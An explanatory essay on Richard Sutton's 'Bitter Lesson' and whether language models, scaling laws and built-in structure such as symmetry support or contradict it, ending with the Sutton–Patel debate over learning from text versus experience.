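# The Bitter Lesson, flexible reasoning and the dispute over world models in language models

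## How language models learn, and what is in dispute

In his short 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that use growing amounts of computation outperform, in the long run, methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. Much of the argument over that claim now concerns language models, the programs behind chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. As developers trained these programs on more text and with more computation each year, the programs became able to write essays, repair software and solve hard mathematics problems. Researchers disagree about whether the training has produced flexible reasoning and an internal model of how the world works, or a very large collection of rules of thumb that work as long as the problems are familiar.

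### Predicting the next token

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The largest networks have trillions of them, according to the glossary in the mathematician Lionel Levine's *Math for AI safety* (2026). The network consists of layers of simple units, or neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. The numbers that pass through the layers for a given input are called activations. They vary with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. During training, an automatic procedure called gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error on the training examples.

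A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts the next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and in ordinary English it averages about three-quarters of a word, by OpenAI's estimate. In *The difference between tokens and words*, Cook ran the sentence "Chuck Mangione plays the flugelhorn." through the software that splits text into tokens. The common name "Chuck" was a single token, but "Mangione" was split into "Mang" and "ione", and "flugelhorn" into "fl", "ug", "el" and "horn". "Trumpet", a more common word, is a single token. Every token has a number in a fixed list, and the network receives those numbers instead of the letters.

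If the sentence is cut off after "Chuck Mangione plays the", the model outputs a probability for every token in the list: it might give a fair amount to "trumpet", some to "piano" and "fl", and almost none to "of". During training the true next token is known, and the penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. For example, if the true token is "fl" and the model gave it a probability of 5%, the loss is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0; at 60% it would be about 0.5. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to make "fl" slightly more probable after the same words. To generate text, the program picks a token from the list, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

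A language model estimates these probabilities by generalising from passages that resemble the present one in some respect. It cannot rely on counting exact matches, because most sentences of any length have never appeared before. In *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?*, Wolfram (2023) asks readers to imagine scanning billions of pages for a phrase and counting which words follow it. He writes that ChatGPT does something similar in effect, except that it matches passages by meaning.

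Much of the dispute is about what a network learns when it learns to predict the next word. After "Mangione plays the", grammar alone narrows the next word to a noun or an adjective, while a fact about Mangione narrows it to one instrument, the flugelhorn. A network could predict that word through a crude association between two words that often occur close together, or through a richer internal record of who Mangione was and what he did. If both give the same probability to "fl", the first piece of "flugelhorn", the loss is the same.

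### From base model to reasoning model

Developers first train a model on this prediction task using a very large body of text, a stage they call pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else reliably. If it receives an exam question, it may answer it or write a second exam question.

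Compute is the amount of calculation that all this takes. It can be counted in steps, just as multiplying 23 by 47 on paper takes four one-digit multiplications and a few additions. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses the standard approximation for training compute, C ≈ 6NT, where N is the number of weights in use and T is the number of tokens processed. Training a model with one billion weights on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ operations in 2025, which would take about three billion billion years at one operation a second. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* takes the 10²⁶ figure from the experts' report.

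After pretraining, developers train the model further. The most relevant part here is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. Each of the model's attempts receives a score, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use this method for several purposes, including to produce models that human raters find more helpful. Mathematics and programming don't require a human rater, because a program can compare the final number with the known answer, or run the code and check whether it passes its tests.

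This automatic checking made reasoning models possible. A chain of thought is text that a model writes while working toward an answer, and a reasoning model is a language model that has learned, mostly through reinforcement learning, to write a long one first. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates the difference with a riddle about a thing that is dark as night in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answers "sugar cube" and then defends the answer line by line, even though sugar is white. A reasoning model considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compares them with the clues and chooses the coffee bean.

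The Chinese company DeepSeek described the training in some detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers took a base model and gave it problems with checkable answers, along with an instruction to write out its reasoning first. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. A set of rules rewarded a correct final answer and a correct layout, and the content of the reasoning earned nothing either way. Each attempt then received a score relative to the other attempts at the same question:

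A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Layout aside, suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are right, with a reward of 1, and 12 are wrong, with a reward of 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the text of the right attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method can therefore only reinforce correct answers that the model already produces occasionally, though the range of such answers may widen during training.

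Over about 10,000 rounds of this, the chains of thought grew steadily longer. The model began to check earlier steps and switch to other approaches, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent. DeepSeek's researchers presented this as a model developing reasoning strategies that nobody had taught it. That claim needs some care, because the base model had already processed much human text in which people work through problems and correct themselves. The chains were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so for the version it named DeepSeek-R1, the company added thousands of examples in a more conversational style and further rounds of training.

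Writing out intermediate steps can help a language model because the network runs its input through the same fixed number of layers for every token, which limits how much it can calculate per token. Suppose the question is how many letters "flugelhorn" has. The network receives the word as four token numbers, without its letters, and a model that must answer at once has to get from those numbers to "10" in one pass. A model with a chain of thought can write that "fl", "ug" and "el" have two letters each and "horn" has four, and then add. As *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) describes, each token the model writes goes back into the input, where later steps can use it. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) proves that even a small increase in the permitted number of steps strictly enlarges the class of problems that transformers, the network design behind most current language models,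 can solve.

However, a chain of thought is not a transcript of the calculation inside the network. *Understanding LLM Failures* lists the ways the two can differ: the written steps may be wrong, they may not have caused the answer, and later steps may not use them. A sensible-looking chain of thought is therefore weak evidence, by itself, of how a model reached its result.

### Fitting the data in more than one way

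Training examples alone never determine how a learner should treat a new case. A child who has heard "walked", "jumped" and "played" will at some point say "goed". Those three words don't require a general rule about adding "-ed", because memorising each verb separately would account for them equally well. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when the data allow several.

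Neural networks have inductive biases too, which come from their design and from the way gradient descent searches for weights. Levine gives the example of a program that researchers trained to collect a coin in a video game. In training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "go to the coin" and "move right" earned exactly the same reward. The program had learned to move right, which researchers could discover only by testing it with the coin somewhere else. For one idealised kind of learning, a theory describes which solution will be learned (roughly, the one that the largest share of nearby weight settings can also produce), but whether this holds for gradient descent is an open problem. For now, Levine writes, researchers can observe how a network has generalised after training, but cannot predict it.

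"Move right" is a heuristic, a rule that gives correct answers in familiar cases without capturing why they are correct. The best-known example comes from dermatology. In *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions*, Narla, Kuprel and colleagues (2018) reported that their network for sorting photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler. Doctors tend to measure the lesions that worry them, so rulers appeared more often in the training photographs of malignant lesions. In the researchers' words, which Melanie Mitchell quotes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, "the algorithm inadvertently 'learned' that rulers are malignant". The rule works well on photographs from the same collection, although it is not based on anything about the skin.

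Such cases are common. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) mentions a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow under the wolves, and another that associated pneumonia with portable X-ray machines. Mitchell describes a similar case in language, a model from 2019 that did very well at judging whether one sentence implies another. It relied on superficial features such as how many words the two sentences shared, and it did far worse on pairs where word overlap didn't indicate the answer.

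Problems that differ in kind from those in a model's training data are out of distribution. Someone who learned to drive in France faces such a problem in England, where steering and braking work as before but the habit of looking left first at a crossing is dangerous. Mitchell gives the example of a program that had mastered Breakout, a video game in which the player bats a ball at a wall of bricks, but could no longer play well when researchers moved the paddle by a few pixels. In dermatology, according to the review *What is AI?*, one group tested another group's network on photographs from a collection not used in its training, and the network misdiagnosed most of the lesions. It is harder to say what is out of distribution for language models, because their training text covers a large part of what people have ever put online and developers disclose little about what is in it.

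### The two questions

One question is whether more compute and data produce reasoning that adapts to unfamiliar problems and discovers new things. Researchers agree that they lower the loss, which measures the error in prediction, and have fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, that predict by how much. But Anderson (2026) points out in *The Geometry of Thought* that these formulas leave open how scale improves reasoning. The loss could fall because a model has learned better general methods, more and finer heuristics, or both. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from training after the base model stage and from longer chains of thought at the time of use. A failure in a base model therefore does not show that a reasoning model will fail in the same way.

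The other question is whether language models contain a model of the world, and in what sense. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, believes they do. He argues that text is a projection of the world, and that a network that learns to predict text accurately learns a compressed and usable representation of the world it describes. Critics such as the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati attribute the models' success to something closer to approximate retrieval from a vast memory. Mitchell describes both positions and adds an intermediate possibility, that the models may have learned heuristics far more numerous and detailed than the ruler rule but just as brittle. "World model" has several competing definitions, and people who seem to contradict each other are sometimes using different ones.

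The two questions are related. A system that models how things work should handle new cases, because it can work out what would happen in them. A system that stores many heuristics should fail when the cases change, as the skin classifier would in a clinic that measured every mole. In practice the connection is weak, since a large enough set of heuristics may cover many new cases, and a network may have a good model of something without using it to answer.

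## Sutton's argument that computation beats built-in knowledge

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, looked back over 70 years of AI research and found the same mistake in one field after another. Researchers built what they knew about a problem into their programs, and programs with less knowledge and more computation later overtook them. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Computation gets steadily cheaper. Its cost per unit has fallen exponentially for decades (for computer chips, people know the trend as Moore's law), so in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, researchers have far more of it.
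2. Search and learning keep improving as compute grows. A search program works through possible courses of action, such as chess moves and the replies to them, and compares where they lead.
3. Built-in human knowledge improves a program at first, but the improvement levels off and the knowledge later gets in the way.
4. In the long run, therefore, general methods that exploit compute win, and by a large margin.

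Sutton gives two reasons why built-in knowledge hinders AI research. Researchers who spend time encoding knowledge have less time for methods that exploit compute, and they become attached to the approach they have worked on. The knowledge also tends to complicate a program, which makes it harder to combine with search or learning at a large scale. He writes that most researchers have worked as if compute were constant, in which case they would be right to rely on what they know, because they would have few other ways to make progress.

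### The four cases

In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using massive search on special hardware. Most computer-chess researchers had instead relied on human understanding of the special structure of chess. Sutton writes that they were poor losers, who objected that brute force was not a general strategy and not how people played.

Go followed about 20 years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into using expert knowledge and special features of the game to avoid search. The programs that succeeded combined search with a value function, which estimates how good a position is. They learned this function by playing against themselves, though AlphaGo, unlike its successor AlphaGo Zero, also learned from human games.

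In the 1970s, the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants encoded knowledge of words, phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unobserved states and estimate how likely each state is to follow another and to produce a given sound. The statistical entrants won. Frederick Jelinek, a pioneer of statistical speech recognition, joked that his recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist. Rogers (2026) quotes the joke in a lecture on the Bitter Lesson.

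Early computer vision programs looked for edges, generalised cylinders (simple solids that approximate the parts of an object) or SIFT features (hand-designed descriptions of small image patches). Neural networks replaced all of these methods. Sutton writes that the networks kept only "the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". In a convolution, the network applies the same small filter at every position in the image, so it can detect the same pattern anywhere.

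In notes on the essay, the physicist Michael Nielsen calls Deep Blue a hybrid of computation and built-in knowledge. It evaluated about 200 million positions per second, but he points out that it did so using roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from chess expertise. One gave a rook about half the usual credit for an open file if the pawn in its way could capture an enemy pawn, and Deep Blue's designers considered that feature critical in the second game against Kasparov. AlphaZero, a later program that learned chess from the rules alone, fits Sutton's account much better. Still, Nielsen guesses, admittedly without evidence, that Deep Blue would have easily beaten the same approach in 1997. Sutton says that methods relying on computation win "ultimately" but doesn't say when, so a researcher with a five-year project can't tell from the essay which method to choose.

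Sutton also picked cases that suit his argument. Better algorithms have contributed far more than better hardware to the factoring of large integers, according to Nielsen, and nobody trains a neural network to serve as a pocket calculator. Nielsen thinks that dismissing these examples as not AI problems comes close to defining AI as whatever hand-written methods do badly.

### Methods of discovery instead of discoveries

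Sutton also argues that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, other agents or symmetries. They should build in only the methods that can find such structure. He wants agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". A designer who took this advice would give a robot a way to learn that objects continue to exist when they are out of sight, rather than programming in that fact.

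This claim doesn't follow from the history. Some facts about space are simple and exact, even though space as a whole may be endlessly complex. The laws of motion, for instance, are the same in every direction. Sutton's own vision example includes such a fact, because convolution builds in the symmetry that an object remains the same object when it moves across the picture.

### Scaling laws

In 2019 the premise that learning keeps improving with compute rested mainly on past cases. Scaling laws express it in numbers. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at the company DeepMind trained over 400 language models, with between 70 million and 16 billion weights or slightly more, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the losses:

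L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited network and unlimited data, since nobody can predict every next word with certainty. The other terms are the additional loss from a finite network and finite data. Researchers named the formula after Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights that the group then trained according to its results.

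The original constants were somewhat inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered most of the data from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, and refitted the formula to 240 of the models.

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

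The original paper printed β as 0.28, and this rounding alone inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. More seriously, the fitting program averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which made it stop before it had found the best constants. At Chinchilla's size, the original constants imply about 70 training tokens per weight, and the corrected ones about 20. Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20, in line with two other methods of estimation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in several ways and confirmed their main advice, which was to increase size and data at about the same rate. The fitting still involves some guesswork, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) notes that the customary ranges of starting values are entirely heuristic.

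As an example, take a model with one billion weights and 20 billion training tokens. The corrected constants give

L = 1.817 + 482/1,350 + 2,085/5,860 ≈ 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.53

With ten times the weights and ten times the tokens, the size penalty shrinks by a factor of 10^0.3478, or about 2.23, and the data penalty by a factor of 10^0.3658, or about 2.32:

L ≈ 1.817 + 0.160 + 0.153 = 2.13

Training compute grows with the product of size and data, so this step takes a hundred times as much compute. The model's typical probability for the true next token (the geometric mean) rises from about 8% to about 12%. Another hundredfold increase in compute would bring the loss to 1.96 and the probability to 14%, and no amount of compute would raise the probability above 16%. The original constants also give a loss of 2.53 for the small model, but 1.90 after the second increase, so two fits can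 give similar losses for the models that researchers have trained but different losses for larger ones.

A lower loss is weak evidence of better reasoning. *Reflections On The Bitter Lesson* (2020) pointed out that researchers don't know how the loss relates to abilities they care about, such as the quality of a translation. One difficulty is that the loss is an average over all tokens, most of which require no reasoning. Suppose that one token in 10,000 completes a calculation or an argument. If the model's probability for those tokens rose from 1% to 90%, its reasoning would have improved enormously, but the average loss would fall by only 0.00045. Conversely, most of the drop from 2.53 to 2.13 could come from better prediction of names, facts and turns of phrase.

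### Cheaper compute and scarce data

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to the essay in *A Better Lesson*, about a week after it appeared. He doubted that compute would keep getting cheaper. He reported that some computer architects saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip stretching from one year to twenty. He also considered power use a problem, since the computers in a self-driving car drew about 2,500 watts, while a human brain needs 20.

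Nielsen also expected Moore's law to weaken gradually. But he guessed that computation per dollar might still improve by a factor of a million or more over the next few decades, through specialised chips, three-dimensional designs and better manufacturing. He also expected organisations to spend far more on training, which they have. Training runs have kept growing so far, even though chips are improving more slowly. But Sutton's argument assumes falling costs rather than rising spending, and no budget can grow exponentially for long.

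Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam and the chip company Qualcomm, published a reply to Sutton in April 2019 and discussed the relative importance of models, data and compute in a TWIML AI interview a month later. His main objection was that data matter as much as compute. A Go program can turn compute into data because the rules of the game provide a perfect simulator, so the program can play itself as many times as needed. A hospital with 200 scans of a rare disease can't generate more this way. Welling argued that when data are scarce, people have to make up for it with assumptions about how the data arise.

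The Chinchilla formula supports him, because it predicts that learning keeps improving with compute only if the data grow too. With the data fixed at 20 billion tokens, the data penalty stays at 0.356, and no network, however large, gets below a loss of 2.17. The model with ten billion weights and 200 billion tokens does better than that.

Brooks added that people need far fewer examples than machines. *Headroom for AI development* puts the gap between people and language models at about four orders of magnitude. Brooks also regarded collecting and labelling huge training sets as another way to build in knowledge. Sutton himself said in 2025 that language models put in "lots of human knowledge", in a remark quoted by Rogers.

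### Convolution and the transformer

Brooks's objection about design is harder to answer. The networks that had transformed computer vision were convolutional, and a person had designed the convolution. He estimated that a network would need many orders of magnitude more computation if it had to learn for itself that objects can appear anywhere in a picture. People also choose the rest of the network's structure and how it learns. In his view, human ingenuity had merely moved into designing the networks, and he called it "sleight of hand" not to count it.

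Later work in vision partly supports Sutton. In 2020 Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced the Vision Transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and learns which patches are relevant to one another. It lacks convolution's assumption that neighbouring pixels matter most. According to *the bitter lesson six years on*, it achieved the best results of its time once it was trained on more than 300 million images. Convolution's built-in assumption had helped while data were limited, but the more general network did better with enough data.

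But the transformer is also a designed architecture. Its central operation, attention, updates each token's activations with information from other tokens, weighted by learned comparisons between them. Without added position markers, a transformer that lets every token attend to every other treats its input as an unordered set, so reordering the tokens reorders the outputs in the same way. This is also a built-in symmetry. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) notes that some such assumption is unavoidable. According to the no-free-lunch theorem, no learning method can outperform all others across all possible tasks unless it makes assumptions about where the data come from.

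It is still unclear how fast an assumption loses its value as data and compute grow. *Bias is the Absence of Data* (Yan, 2025) quotes Sutskever as saying that most methods fail to help at scale because they are "extra training data in disguise". If he is right, the benefit of built-in knowledge should disappear once real data are plentiful.

### Experiments on symmetry

Physical symmetry allows a clean test of built-in knowledge because designers can state the symmetry exactly. A network f is equivariant under a set of transformations if f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every transformation g and every input x. For example, if the transformations are rotations, turning the whole scene by 90 degrees also turns the network's prediction by 90 degrees. An ordinary network has to learn this from examples.

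Suppose the loss falls with compute C as L = F/C^γ. If a built-in symmetry only lowers F, the equivariant network keeps the same proportional lead over an ordinary network at every compute budget. If the symmetry also raises the exponent γ, the lead grows. The ordinary network can catch up, as Sutton would predict, only if it has the larger exponent.

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) ran this comparison at Qualcomm in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*. They simulated 400,000 scenes in which three to ten rigid objects fall and collide. They then trained a standard transformer and an equivariant transformer of similar layout to predict an object's next position from its surface at the two preceding moments. Training budgets ranged from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations. The fitted curves for loss, where C is the training budget in operations, were 1.03/C^0.268 for the standard network and 0.14/C^0.236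 for the equivariant one. The equivariant network had about half the loss at every budget tested.

Taken literally, the two curves would meet at around 10²⁷ operations, since the standard network has the slightly larger exponent. But the uncertainty ranges of the exponents overlap almost completely, and 10²⁷ is a hundred million times the largest budget in the experiment, so the data are compatible with either a permanent lead for the equivariant network or a slow catch-up by the standard one. The lead is also smaller in practice than the curves suggest. With an exponent of 0.268, the standard network needs about 13 times the compute to halve its loss, and Brehmer and colleagues report that runs with the same nominal number of operations could differ tenfold in running time, partly because their equivariant code used the hardware inefficiently.

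The equivariant network's lead was much larger when data were scarce. Training the standard network on randomly rotated and shifted copies of the scenes closed that gap if it went through the data thousands of times. However, the researchers had built into both networks the knowledge that the objects are rigid, after finding that this improved the results substantially.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found a stronger effect. Their networks predicted the energy of a molecule and the forces on its atoms, which chemists otherwise obtain from expensive quantum calculations. The training set held 34 million examples. Four kinds of network, with increasingly detailed geometry built in, had increasingly large exponents:

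| Network | Built-in geometry | γ | Error left after ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNN | no rotational symmetry | 0.142 | 72% |
| MC-EGNN | vectors that turn with the molecule | 0.173 | 67% |
| GemNet-OC | distances and angles, which rotation leaves unchanged | 0.255 | 56% |
| eSEN | more complex geometric quantities that turn with the molecule | 0.403 | 40% |

Here the networks with more symmetry extend their lead as compute grows, the opposite of what Sutton's third premise predicts. The lead also grew when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured compute in hours on identical hardware, which deals with the objection about slow code. The four networks differ in more than symmetry, but the exponent also rose within a single design, eSEN, as they let it handle more complex geometric quantities. Penalizing an unconstrained network for breaking the symmetry did not improve its exponent and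 made training take six times as much compute.

These experiments are small by the standards of language models, since each network had to fit on a single graphics processor. They also leave out the plain transformer, the most relevant general design, because its training was unstable. AlphaFold 3, a prominent 2024 program that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, is evidence on the other side. It does not use an equivariant network, and Brehmer and colleagues mention that its developers saw no benefit in one.

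### Language models in place of specialised ones

A general model might also learn the missing structure from a description of the problem in words. Rezaee reviewed 186 papers on this possibility, covering nine kinds of data, including tables, graphs, time series, chemistry and protein structure. Language models were competitive in some cases, such as when there were few training examples or the data came with a lot of text, but they had not replaced specialised networks in general.

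Rezaee describes a study in which Tan and colleagues removed the language model from three well-known forecasting systems. The systems then predicted as well or better, and took up to a thousand times less time to train and run. In another study, Fatemi and colleagues described the same graph (a set of points with links between them) in different words, and a model's accuracy changed by between 5 and 62 percentage points depending on the task. Researchers working on proteins, tables and chemistry each tried a language-based approach, found it insufficient and added a separate component for structure. Rezaee concludes that specialisation is "relocated rather than eliminated", much as Brooks had said of human ingenuity.

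One person screened all the papers, and a check of the selection rule found only moderate agreement with a second rater. The review is also a poor test of Sutton's claim in one respect, because a language model that reads a table as text is only one kind of general method. TabPFN, which Rezaee treats as the strong general competitor, is another. It has no language model and little structure specific to tables. Its useful assumptions came mostly from training on a very large number of artificial prediction tasks.

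### Tenenbaum's structured models of thought

In *Language Is Not All You Need*, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum (2026) directly rejects Sutton's advice about minds. He argues that animals and small children learn so much from so little because their brains are built from the start to model the physical world, predict the effects of actions and choose which to take. He contrasts "growing up" from such a beginning with "scaling up" a system that starts with only a mechanism for learning patterns.

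His alternative uses probabilistic programs, which are code that includes random choices. Each run produces one way a situation might develop, and many runs show how likely each outcome is. To predict whether a tower of blocks will fall, a program by Battaglia and Hamrick reconstructs the tower from a picture and simulates the next few moments with approximate physics. Its answers closely match people's judgements, with no training on towers. The same approach works nearly as well for less familiar questions, such as whether more red or more yellow blocks will land on the floor if someone bumps the table. Tenenbaum and colleagues then replaced the picture with a verbal description, which a language model translated into simulation code. The results were almost as close to people's judgements as before.

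By comparison, in a January 2025 study by Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, language models that accept images had trouble matching people's judgements about similar towers, though they could name the colours of the blocks. Those models are now old. The study also measured agreement with people rather than accuracy about the towers, which is a suitable measure for a theory of the mind.

Tenenbaum acknowledges that in every domain where such models work well, cognitive scientists wrote at least part of the code by hand, a weakness Sutton would have expected. His group responded with a system that writes a small model for each new situation. In one example, a language model is told who beat whom in a series of canoe races and that one contestant had a stomach virus. It proposes which factors matter and writes a program that connects them, and the program estimates how strong each contestant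 is. In early tests, the system's answers were closer to people's than those of a language model alone. The system goes some way towards what Sutton asked for, because it finds the contents of each model itself with the help of a language model that acquired its knowledge from training at scale, but the framework for inference is still built in.

### A strong and a weak reading

People who cite the Bitter Lesson often mean different things by it. ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* separates a "soft" version, that methods based on computation have historically beaten those based on human knowledge, from a "hard" one, that scale is all you need. For a system designer, the hard version means building in nothing, while the soft version means preferring whatever improves most as compute grows, no matter how much structure it contains.

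The strong reading of Sutton's argument is false if taken literally, because every learning method has some inductive bias, and the transformer has a lot of built-in structure. A milder version, that researchers should build in as little as possible, fits the Vision Transformer and AlphaZero but not the molecular experiments, where the networks with the most built-in structure gained the most from extra compute.

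The weak reading fits nearly all of this evidence and explains why chess features and phoneme rules lost while some symmetries have remained useful. Experts had to add the features and rules one at a time, and many were only roughly true. Rotational symmetry is exact, and a designer who builds it in once has nothing to add when the network grows a thousandfold. The DeepMind researcher Danilo Rezende, whom Nielsen quotes, suggested that the Bitter Lesson applies mainly where human knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. Most of what people know about language and everyday reasoning is of that kind.

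The weak reading could become empty if "whatever improves most" just means the method that won. It has content only if researchers measure the slopes beforehand, at several budgets, and predict that the method with the steeper slope will win. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's results are clear enough for such a prediction within the range they tested. In Brehmer and colleagues' experiment, the slopes were too similar to show which network would win at much larger budgets.

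## Human text or trial and error: whether language models are a case of the Bitter Lesson

People who want to build larger language models often cite the Bitter Lesson, because pretraining turns extra compute into better predictions with little help from experts. Sutton is less sure that language models fit the lesson. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he agreed that they use massive computation, but said they also rely on a great deal of human knowledge and improve as developers add more. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. If that happens, language models would be another example of the mistake he described in 2019, with human knowledge coming from the internet instead of from chess experts' rules.

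Sutton uses "experience" to mean what happens when an agent acts, observes the result and sometimes receives a reward. Text records what other people did and said.

### Goals, ground truth and learning during use

Sutton follows the computer scientist John McCarthy in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Patel suggested that a language model does have a goal, to predict the next token. Sutton replied that predicting tokens doesn't influence them. In the training text, the next word after "Mangione plays the" is the same whatever the model guesses.

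Sutton argued that without a goal there is no ground truth, meaning nothing that shows whether an action was right. If a chess program gives up its queen, the result of the game later provides feedback on that move. When a language model advises someone about a burn, it produces the kind of advice people write, but nothing in its training on text defines the right advice. For the same reason, Sutton rejected Patel's proposal that text provides a prior, a reasonable starting belief that later trial and error can improve. He argued that a prior has to be a belief about something, and that without ground truth there is nothing for it to be about.

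Sutton also objects that language models don't learn while people use them. Their weights stay fixed, so an unexpected reply doesn't change the network. He connects this with what he calls the big world hypothesis, that the world is too large for anyone to teach an agent everything in advance. A new employee, for example, becomes useful by learning what particular clients like and how the company works, and no training set contains that.

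Patel answered that language models trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematical problems seem to have the goal of solving them. Such training had by then brought models to gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but he considered mathematics a special case, closer to planning, in which the consequences can be computed from the assumptions, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned.

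That concession limits the argument about goals and ground truth to base models and to subjects without a checkable reward. Programming is a harder case for Sutton than mathematics, because a model that writes code, runs it and reads the error message has acted and observed a consequence, although in a small and artificial world.

They also disagreed about how people learn. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare the meat safely, so each generation has to imitate its elders. Sutton agreed but thought such imitation was a thin layer on top of trial and error and prediction, which people share with other animals. Squirrels learn all about their world without going to school, and in his view researchers who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

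### Patel's second thoughts

About a week later, Patel's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* restated Sutton's position in terms of compute, which makes it stronger. Most of the compute used for a language model goes to running it for users, and the model learns nothing from this. Even its reinforcement learning uses problems that people have chosen and prepared. If the Bitter Lesson favours whatever makes the best use of growing compute, language models use that compute poorly.

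Patel still disagreed about the starting point. He described imitation as reinforcement learning with very short episodes, in which the model guesses one token and receives a reward based on the probability it assigned to the actual token. The comparison leaves out that in reinforcement learning the model's choice determines what comes next, so it can discover where an unusual choice leads. In pretraining, the text continues as its author wrote it, whatever the model guesses.

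Patel's practical point, which doesn't depend on the comparison, is that nobody could have trained a network from random weights to win Olympiad medals by reward alone, because it would never have produced a correct proof to reward. He borrowed Sutskever's analogy between pretraining data and fossil fuels. Fossil fuels will run out, but no society could have gone directly from water wheels to solar panels. Patel considered it a question of words whether a model of what people would write counts as a model of the world, as long as it helps the system begin to learn from ground truth.

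Patel conceded more on learning during use. An attempt at a problem may be tens of thousands of tokens long, but feedback of only "right" or "wrong" carries at most one bit of information. If the model solves the problem 2% of the time, the feedback carries about 0.14 bits on average. Animals, by contrast, learn from everything they see along the way. Patel imagined letting a model decide when to train itself on what it has observed, but he was agnostic about whether this would work. If language models do reach human-level intelligence first, he wrote, the systems they build next will almost certainly follow Sutton's design.

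Both men therefore expect learning from experience to win eventually, but they disagree about whether text is a useful first stage or a trap. Sutton argues from history that researchers could always have started with human knowledge and added scalable methods later, but that in practice this went badly because they became attached to the knowledge. He admitted he was speculating that attachment was the reason. Elsewhere in the interview he called the Bitter Lesson an observation about 70 years of history that need not hold for the next 70.

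### What happened when Go programs stopped learning from people

The best-known comparison comes from Go. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and random moves, and learned only from games against itself. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports that after three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee.

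The two programs also differed in design, so the score doesn't measure the effect of the human games alone. In a cleaner test in the same paper, the developers trained a network of the new design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, and at first it also played better. But the self-taught network overtook it within 24 hours of training and ended up stronger.

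Sutton told Patel that AlphaZero, which extended the method to chess and other games, improved on AlphaGo because it dropped human knowledge and learned from experience. Patel drew the milder conclusion that human data merely stop helping much at sufficient scale, since AlphaGo was already better than any person despite having trained on them.

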